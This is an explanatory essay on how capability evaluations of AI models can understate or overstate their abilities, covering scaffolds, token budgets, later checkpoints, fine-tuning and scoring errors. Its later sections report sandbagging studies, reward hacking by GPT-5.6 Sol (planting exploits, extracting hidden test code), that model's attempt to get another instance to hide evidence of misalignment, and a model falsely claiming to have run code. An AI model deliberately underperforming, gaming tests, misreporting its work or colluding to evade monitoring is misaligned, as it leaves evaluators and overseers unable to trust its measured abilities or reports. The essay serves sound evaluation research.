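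METR then looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and read those transcripts for technical faults. This check favours Claude Code and Codex, because METR did not search for faults in ReAct and Triframe in the same way. METR also ran its usual check for cheating on the new runs.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them, which suggests Triframe did better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

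These percentages show how often one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. If the difference between Claude Code and ReAct had a standard error of 0.3 doublings (an illustrative figure), a tie in the samples would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an advantage of about half a doubling for Claude Code. The result is therefore good evidence against a large gain but weaker evidence against a modest one.

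The transcripts suggest why the products did not do better. Besides GPT-5 offering help to an absent user and Opus 4.5 sticking to a poor plan, METR saw Opus 4.5 waste queries to a function in a task that allows only a limited number of them. In several runs, it used most of the queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. A person watching would probably have stepped in, and METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tasks run without human input. The tasks probably also differ from the work the products usually do.

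METR says its wrappers were still rough and thinks that extra prompting against giving up early could make the agents moderately better. The token budget might have been too small for Claude Code, but quadrupling it barely changed the horizon. METR also tested plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex, though METR doubts that the switch would more than double the horizon. A doubling would matter little to someone tracking a trend over years, but it would use up the whole margin of a certifier whose limit is one doubling above the estimate.

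METR's earlier trials had similar results. Claude Code did not greatly improve the performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Opus 4. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, a difference of at least 1.4 doublings, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also did worse than METR's usual one, which METR had improved over many more iterations.

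A footnote to the February study reports that, in preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The study therefore compared each commercial product with whichever of METR's two default scaffolds worked better for its model. The footnote matters for certification because a tester who runs every model in one scaffold will underestimate some of them, even if the scaffold is good.

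### The same tasks under Vivaria and Inspect

METR got more evidence about scaffold effects when it moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from AISI. The move also changed the scaffolds and prompts. METR revised its task suite at about the same time, but it also compared five models on the old tasks alone. The last column of the table converts the change in the 50% horizon into doublings.

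| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −0.10 |

METR checked the differences with paired t-tests, which compare a model's scores task by task so that variation in task difficulty doesn't obscure the result. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, the older platform. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Because a newer setup can be worse, a certifier who repeats a test with newer software should not assume that the new figure replaces the old one. If both tests were sound, the higher result better indicates what the model can do.

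However, the individual changes are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third without a significant difference in its scores. When METR reran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on both platforms with the new suite, o3 no longer did worse under Inspect, with a horizon of 119 minutes compared with 116 under Vivaria. Across the five models in the table, the average size of the shift is about 0.3 doublings, part of which must be ordinary variation between runs.

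### When the scaffold withholds memory

The effects have been much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that the model has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

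When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. This is a post-evaluation gain in the strict sense, because the model and the games stayed the same. However, the result comes from OpenAI's account of its own model, which ends by recommending the company's API.

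ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, has since measured the effect itself with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results on the semi-private games for two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

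Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With both harnesses at the maximum level, the score rises from 62.7% to 98.6%. The gap is far wider at the low level, where the model scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the other. The amount of thinking per action therefore hardly mattered when memory was preserved. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the set of games against $26,000, whereas gains from larger token budgets increase the user's costs.

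ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all providers alike, much as AISI keeps its small token cap to make models comparable over time. But any customer can turn on the features that changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result, so a certifier would have to include them even when estimating H* only for ordinary users.

*AI co-mathematician* reports that its system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while the Gemini 3.1 Pro model it builds on solved 19%. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers never saw the problems.

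The 29-point gain can't all be credited to the scaffold. The baseline used Epoch AI's standard scaffold, which provides Python but caps tokens. The co-mathematician had no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem, and one of its agents could call Gemini Deep Think, a separate and stronger reasoning system. The comparison therefore shows what a certifier wants to know, which is how much a well-equipped user could get from Google's models, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from organising the work better. The co-mathematician also failed two problems that at least one earlier system had solved.

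### One model in several coding scaffolds

Comparisons on coding benchmarks are closer to METR's, because several groups have run the same model in different scaffolds. Many of these comparisons come from public leaderboards. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects them for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software faults, and for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

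Other results come from planned tests. Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro and ran three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of the repaired version. *SWE-Serve* (2026) covers 53 tasks on the software that serves AI models to users, with three runs per scaffold. Both studies include mini-SWE-agent, a general scaffold of about 100 lines of code.

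| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4 (Gemini CLI) | 80.2 (TongAgents) | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 76.4 (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 (SWE-agent) | 53.6 (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9 (Anthropic's own) | 4.1 |
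| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 (SEAL) | 55.4 (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1 (Pi) | 91.6 (OpenCode) | 7.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0 (Pi) | 97.7 (OpenCode) | 1.7 |
| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | 69.8 (Claude Code) | 75.5 (mini-SWE-agent) | 5.7 |
| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 (Codex) | 75.5 (mini-SWE-agent) | 1.9 |

The widest ranges come from leaderboards, where teams choose their own prompts and spend different amounts. On Terminal-Bench with Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness used a median of 755,000 input tokens per trial, compared with 79,000 for the benchmark's reference scaffold, Terminus 2. It also ran out of time on 7.9% of trials, compared with 18.2% for Terminus 2. Some of its lead therefore comes from using the available budget more fully. Meta-Harness was produced by an automated search over scaffold designs, and according to the survey, such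 a search can overfit to one benchmark. The range between best and worst results also tends to widen as entries are added, whether or not the new scaffolds are good.

Part of the 9.5-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro may come from the model looking up answers. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with open network access copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those successes held up once they blocked the site. A scaffold with better web tools would have had an advantage unrelated to programming on the original benchmark. Nobody has shown that this explains Claude Code's lead there, but it is a reason to put more weight on the repaired version of the benchmark.

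Claude Code ranks first in one row of the table and last in two. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where models run a simulated company, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also did worse than in a minimal scaffold, because they took far fewer turns per simulated day. These results make it less likely that the ties METR found between scaffolds are peculiar to its tasks.

Small samples can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks with a simulated customer. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as four tasks, and ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models. But repeating one test unchanged moved the score by two tasks. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs in which computing resources and random seeds shifted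 the pass rate even with the model and scaffold fixed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that for frontier models of similar ability, the scaffold often explains at least as much of the variation in scores on long tasks as the model does. They say an experiment varying both could refute this claim. Dan and colleagues ran such an experiment, although with open-weight models. In their runs, the model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, the scaffold 0.3%, and the particular pairing of the two another 0.4%. Most of the rest was variation between tasks and between runs.

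The result is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim, but it isn't conclusive. Two of the three models solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for any scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, where there was more room, the scaffold had a large effect on one model, Inkling, which solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that a scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total. In detailed results from Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 96.6% in Pi, but 98.9% in at least one of the two. An attacker who can recognise success could try both scaffolds to get the higher rate. A second run in the same scaffold might have produced much of that gain, so a certifier should not count it once for scaffolds and again for repeated attempts.

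### Why METR's tasks show so little effect

The ARC-AGI-3 result is consistent with the ties METR found between scaffolds. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold removed that access. In each of METR's comparisons, both scaffolds let the model work in a loop, run commands and see a record of what it had done. Once a model can do all three, a different scaffold can only refine how it works.

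Newer models also depend less on refined scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 20 points and Opus 4.5's by four. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which is a hundred lines long, and 77.6% with OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold that includes a web browser. A likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that has learned to plan, test and recover from mistakes in this way doesn't need a scaffold to make it do so.

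METR also chooses a scaffold for each model on its development tasks, so its baseline already includes the obvious gains. A tester who skipped this step could see a larger effect from Claude Code. And horizons are poorly suited to detecting small differences, as the example of half a doubling showed.

None of METR's comparisons involved a scaffold that somebody had optimised for the test tasks, though a well-funded group could build one for the tasks it cares about. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated method that rewrote the scaffold around GPT-5.4 and raised its Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%. On the curve METR fits, a rise in the success rate from p to p′ on tasks of a given length corresponds to a horizon gain, in doublings, of

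(ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))) / β

With a β of 0.6, the gain is about 0.6 doublings. This conversion is rough because Terminal-Bench tasks vary in length and have a different slope. It also assumes the improvement would carry over to tasks on which nobody tuned the scaffold.

### The dispute over an overhang

Some people in AI safety argue that these tests miss most of the problem because today's models contain a large overhang, meaning ability that nobody has yet drawn out. Developers hurry to train the next model instead of exploring the current one, and users took years to discover much of what GPT-3 could do. In three years, the argument goes, people will know how to get far more out of today's models, so a model that tests below a limit may already be above it.

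Many programmers felt that the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex transformed their work during 2025, and some critics made the narrower complaint that METR's horizons missed this change because METR tested models in plainer scaffolds. The February comparison is fairly good evidence against this complaint for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A product can transform a programmer's work through convenience and steady supervision without extending what the model can finish alone.

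Skeptics of the larger claim reply that reinforcement learning has already elicited most of the easily accessible ability, at least on tasks that a program can score. In their experience, current models fail at hard programming problems because they reason badly, which no scaffold fixes. Some still guess that enormous spending on tokens could make abilities available six to twelve months earlier. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would be 0.9 to 1.7 doublings of the time horizon.

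One way to test the larger claim is to see whether an old model in its best scaffold can match a new one. The survey's Terminal-Bench 2.0 figures suggest that it can't. GPT-5 reached 49.6% in its best scaffold, while the later GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.7% in its worst. But nobody has had three years to work on GPT-5, so the comparison can't rule out improvements that take that long to find.

The two sides disagree less about messier work, where success is hard to score and models have had less practice. METR notes that agents able to solve hour-long coding tasks have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Those who believe in an overhang attribute much of this to thin scaffolds and a lack of training, and some of their opponents agree. The opponents propose assuming, as a bound, that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy tasks as it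 already is at the coding tasks it trained on. A horizon measured on software would then be a cautious estimate for everything else.

The bound fails if testers have underestimated the model on the well-practised tasks too. They may not notice, because a model in an unsuitable scaffold usually just looks weak. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed poor at puzzle games until OpenAI read its attempts and found that the scaffold was erasing its reasoning after every move.

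## Further training, later checkpoints and withheld capability

Further training changes a model's weights, unlike token budgets and scaffolds. It can lengthen the model's time horizon either by drawing out an ability the model already has or by teaching it a new one. The distinction matters for a margin because the gains from teaching new abilities have no natural limit, and enough extra training amounts to building the developer's next model.

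### METR's 2024 attempt to size a margin

In March 2024, METR made what seems to be the first attempt to measure an elicitation gap in order to set a margin. Its example protocol for dangerous-capability tests suggested an allowance for later improvements, and METR wanted a rough idea of how large those improvements could be. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing broken servers, building small web services and estimating unusual quantities without internet access. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens.

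METR first ran versions of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold. The base model solved 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's June 2023 release solved 30%. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, which turned the base model from a text predictor into a usable assistant. METR then improved the scaffold around the June model, adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model (a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings) picked the best. Together these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%.

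METR gives an uncertainty of ±6 points for each of the last two scores, and the rise from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Under the previous section's rough conversion, OpenAI's 25 points correspond to about 3.5 doublings of the time horizon, and METR's 8 points to about 0.6.

The measured gains might be too high. METR picked tasks it expected to separate these agents, and kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on part of them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so that model's 5% score is probably too low. But METR may also have underestimated the gap. OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed only supervised training on examples, and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR also left out several obvious techniques,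 such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Finally, its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have optimised less, leaving more room for easy gains.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once it has been competently trained to act as an agent. Later evidence on scaffolds mostly supports this, including the near ties between scaffolds that METR found in 2026, but evidence on token budgets does not. METR's 2024 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, while the models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving at a hundred times that budget. A margin based on the 2024 study would not have covered the two to three doublings that AISI later found from larger token budgets alone.

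### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also keep training a model after testers have measured it, and save a newer version, called a checkpoint. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the first checkpoint it tested finished the simulated attack The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of its 32 steps on average. That checkpoint did not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial control systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

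With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the difference on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good at it, nine successes in twenty attempts would still favour the newer one by at least this much about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and other tests make chance a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend, while the newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead.

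The new checkpoint therefore equalled roughly four months of ordinary progress. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, that is a little under one doubling of the cyber horizon, though the 90% interval for the seven-month estimate is three to thirteen months.

Epoch AI also identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic gave its first outside partners in April. A certificate based on AISI's first results would have described a weaker model with the same name as the one those partners had.

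Under the strictest rule, any changed checkpoint counts as a new model, so the certificate applies to one exact set of weights and ends with any further training. A certifier could check this easily by recording a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. But every small correction would then require a full test, and METR's tests take at least one to two weeks.

A looser rule could let a certificate carry over to a later checkpoint if the developer has done only a limited, declared amount of further training and a short retest finds no improvement. The retest would need enough attempts to detect an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 60% on a single task, a tester needs about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, four times as many as AISI made. The rule would also have to cover changes outside the weights, since OpenAI nearly tripled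 GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games without changing the weights.

For harms inside the developer, later checkpoints already belong to the developer's H*. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it accounted for them by extrapolating OpenAI's past rate of improvement. The 97.5th percentile of this projection was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, 2.3 doublings above the measured 2 hours 42 minutes. METR judged even this too short to enable the threats it was considering, but the projection assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

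### What fine-tuning can recover

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, is also a form of elicitation. To measure how much ability it recovers, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The score with the password gave them a target, which no one has for an ordinary model.

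On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Poor demonstrations were much less useful. Models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but often stayed far below the target, regardless of the number of examples.

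Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, where the only feedback was whether each answer was correct. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model initially imitated a model so weak that it gave too few correct answers to reward.

Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning both get harder to use near the limit of a model's time horizon. A person needs two working days to demonstrate a 16-hour task, and reinforcement learning has no successes to reward if the model currently fails every such task. A stronger model could supply the demonstrations, but for a frontier model, a stronger one may not exist.

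Other work tries to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it by measuring how much training is needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap that a pretrained model starts with. So few parameters presumably can't store a new skill. *Bits That Count* similarly reports that a few bits of information from a single example can unlock a large share of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability.

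The effect also depends on model size. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. A gap measured on a small model could therefore greatly understate the gap in a large one.

A similar approach might help an auditor find out what is latent in a model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of an unwanted behaviour while updating only a fraction of the trainable parameters, then compared the result with updating all of them. Other researchers had already found, through a large search over prompts, that one of these models, Qwen3.6-35B, sometimes claims to have run code when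 it hasn't. For this behaviour, updating 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of updating all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

The model is capable of all these behaviours, though, and a certifier wants to know about skills it may lack. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with other audit methods under realistic conditions.

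### Who can train the model

Customers of a closed model can fine-tune it only in the ways the provider supports. Anyone who holds the weights can choose the training method, run reinforcement learning for as long as they can pay for it, and train away refusals. Testers need at least the access that the relevant users will have. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that presumably lacks the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning.

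*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes elicitation testing as using a red team to stand in for the people who might misuse the model. This is sound if the red team has more labour and skill than those people. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. While the weights stay on secure servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results become worrying.

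A developer can repeat its tests after publishing a model's weights, but it can't withdraw the model. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover all the methods people will invent while the model is in use. Gains from a few months of work on earlier models are a poor guide to how much those methods will add.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

The measured gains so far come from models that testers assume were using their full ability. A model may instead sandbag, meaning that it conceals part of its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this could result from the model's own strategy, a dishonest developer, or an accident, for instance when training meant to remove a dangerous skill only hides it.

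A margin estimated from past elicitation gains does not account for sandbagging. The elicitation gap G, measured in doublings, is the sum of U, what better methods would add for a model that is trying, and W, what the model withholds. Past gains provide an estimate of U but not of W, because an ability that a model has successfully withheld is recorded as a gain of zero.

A larger margin doesn't solve the problem of deliberate underperformance. A margin of M doublings lowers the pass mark from T to T/2^M. This catches more of the models whose measured horizons fall short for ordinary reasons, because their shortfall doesn't depend on the pass mark. But a model that is underperforming in order to pass has a reason to stay below whatever mark it expects, so the withheld capability W can grow with M. Extra runs don't help either, because they only narrow the interval around a horizon the model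 has deliberately lowered.

Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to find them. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, prompting the models and examining their internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it had classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

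Restoring the hidden performance was easier than detecting that a model had hidden it. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues showed this for one of the models only after the game, because the relevant tasks involved tools, as METR's longer tasks do, and the second team had no time to set up the training.

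The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. It also raised one sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, although the password that unlocked its hidden performance added only 13. The size of the increase therefore doesn't measure how much a model withheld. This is a serious flaw in a detection method, but a certifier who needs a cautious estimate of H* can still use the score after training, because it is the relevant score if users can train the model and is on the high side if they can't.

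The evidence is thin, though, because both sandbagging models came from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. Training on other tasks did not reliably restore performance, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found that it often did. A certifier would therefore need correct demonstrations of the kind of task being tested.

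### The assumptions behind a bound

According to Redwood Research, this kind of training gives an upper bound on a model's ability only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, because training can only correct underperformance that occurs during training. This is hard to guarantee with few tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on half of them, a single task on which the model underperforms has an even chance of being in the test set, where training doesn't correct it directly.

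The training must also penalise underperformance, which requires either graders who can recognise weak work or demonstrations as good as the model's own best. Training an agent to imitate people may make it worse, since agents work differently. On RE-Bench, METR's suite of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do.

Even then, the training has to remove the behaviour with the few examples available. Redwood Research thinks this is likely in simple cases, because not holding back is easy to learn, just as a few examples are enough to remove refusals. It is less confident about abilities that may not come directly from training, such as learning on the job over a month, which would matter most for very long horizons. It would accept some remaining underperformance if a safety margin covers it. A margin can therefore still be useful after the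 certifier has trained against sandbagging, but it only needs to cover the underperformance that remains.

A certifier could instead argue that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests looking for three signs: the model can't come up with a sandbagging strategy, its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. METR made a similar case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's results matched expectations and its reasoning showed no evidence of sandbagging, but METR called its own evidence weak.

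The case has become harder to make since then. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

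### Which gaps a margin can cover

A margin works when future gains resemble past ones and the gap does not depend on the margin itself. Fine-tuning through a provider's interface could meet both conditions, because the provider controls which methods its customers can use. But suitable data are lacking. The results above are mostly accuracy scores from open models far smaller than frontier systems, and they don't convert well into horizons. For now, a certifier would do better to fine-tune the model under test and remeasure its horizon than to add a margin.

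A margin can also cover later checkpoints if the certificate limits how much further training the developer may do and how much time may pass before a retest. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest allowing about one doubling for a single update, but this estimate rests on only one pair. An open-weight model has no such limits, so its certifier needs to forecast what other people will manage to do with it.

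Checking for deliberate underperformance requires evidence about how the developer trained and tested the model. In its 2025 assessment, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements independently, but someone with access to OpenAI's training records and internal test results could check most of them.

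By June 2026, METR was arguing that outsiders can't tell from pre-deployment tests whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that they need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Without that access, a certifier can still add a margin to the measured horizon, but the certificate should state that it assumes the model was trying to do well on the tests.

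## Errors that make the measured horizon too high

A model's measured horizon is shorter if the model holds back on the test, the scaffold is poor, or the token budget is small, but other errors lengthen it. The measured horizon is a lower bound only for a given set of tasks and scoring method, because H(m, e), the horizon under one form of elicitation, depends on the tasks, the testers' estimates of how long people need for them, and what the scoring program accepts. If the program accepts unusable work, the measured horizon can be too high even when the testers did little to elicit the model.

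The error ε in the published number therefore consists of chance error, which the bootstrap estimates, and a bias b, measured in doublings. The bias is positive when the measured horizon is too high for the work the certifier cares about, and extra runs don't reduce it.

### Cheating on the tasks

The largest known upward error comes from cheating, or reward hacking, which METR's reviewers look for after each test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

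Under its standard rule, METR marks such runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Dropping the runs instead gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. Counting the runs as successes gives a horizon beyond 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

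All three figures come from the same runs, yet the highest is over 4.5 doublings above the lowest. A cheating run shows little about whether the model could have done the task honestly. The right estimate is 11.3 hours if the model could have done none of the tasks it cheated on, but if it could have done all of them, its horizon is too long to measure. METR believes the model is not far beyond its competitors, but it bases this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

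GPT-5.4 may be an earlier and smaller case. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when exploits count, a difference of 1.2 doublings. The article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence.

Even the standard rule gives too high a figure if reviewers miss some of the cheating. If one in ten of the runs that should have failed passes through an unnoticed exploit, a recorded success rate of 50% means a true rate of 44%, and with a slope β of 0.6 the horizon is 0.37 doublings too long. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt that raises the score may therefore have elicited more ability or more cheating, and a certifier has to read the runs to tell which.

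### How the fitted curve lengthens strong models' horizons

By March 2026, METR had corrected an error in its curve fitting, a penalty proportional to β² that made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model's data are mostly successes on tasks shorter than its horizon. A shallow curve that matches those successes falls too slowly on longer tasks, so it reaches 50% at too long a task length. For weak models, whose data come mostly from tasks longer than their horizons, the penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizon.

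The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, but the curve still causes a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, though models occasionally fail them. Because the fit maximises likelihood, a failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one with a predicted chance of one in two. The program reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. This is why counting Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes cut its 50% horizon and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

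METR tried several ways around this problem:

- A reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the curve can stay steep and still allow for a few careless failures.
- A Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic one, so failures on easy tasks are less surprising.
- A least-squares fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, which limits the influence of any single task.
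- A common slope for all models prevents a few odd failures from flattening one model's curve.
- A rolling average uses only tasks within a factor of two of a given length, so results on one-minute tasks cannot affect the estimate at eight hours.

The table gives the effects of these curves and of three other changes that METR considered.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizons of recent models | 80% horizons |
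|---|---|---|
| Other success curves | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | mostly within 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 down 40% | mostly down |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | down 10–15% | little change |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | down about 30% (range 0–60%) | up about 20% (range 0–50%) |

Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks, around 15% of the suite, are excluded. The drop comes from a handful of results. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, and on four of these Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the measured horizon.

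Noise in the task lengths can make the measured horizon too high. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without a human time fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated, so a model that solves a supposed 20-hour task may have done only ten hours' worth of work. For the 80% horizon, the main error comes from long tasks listed as short, which lower the measured horizon because the model's failures on them look like failures on easy work.

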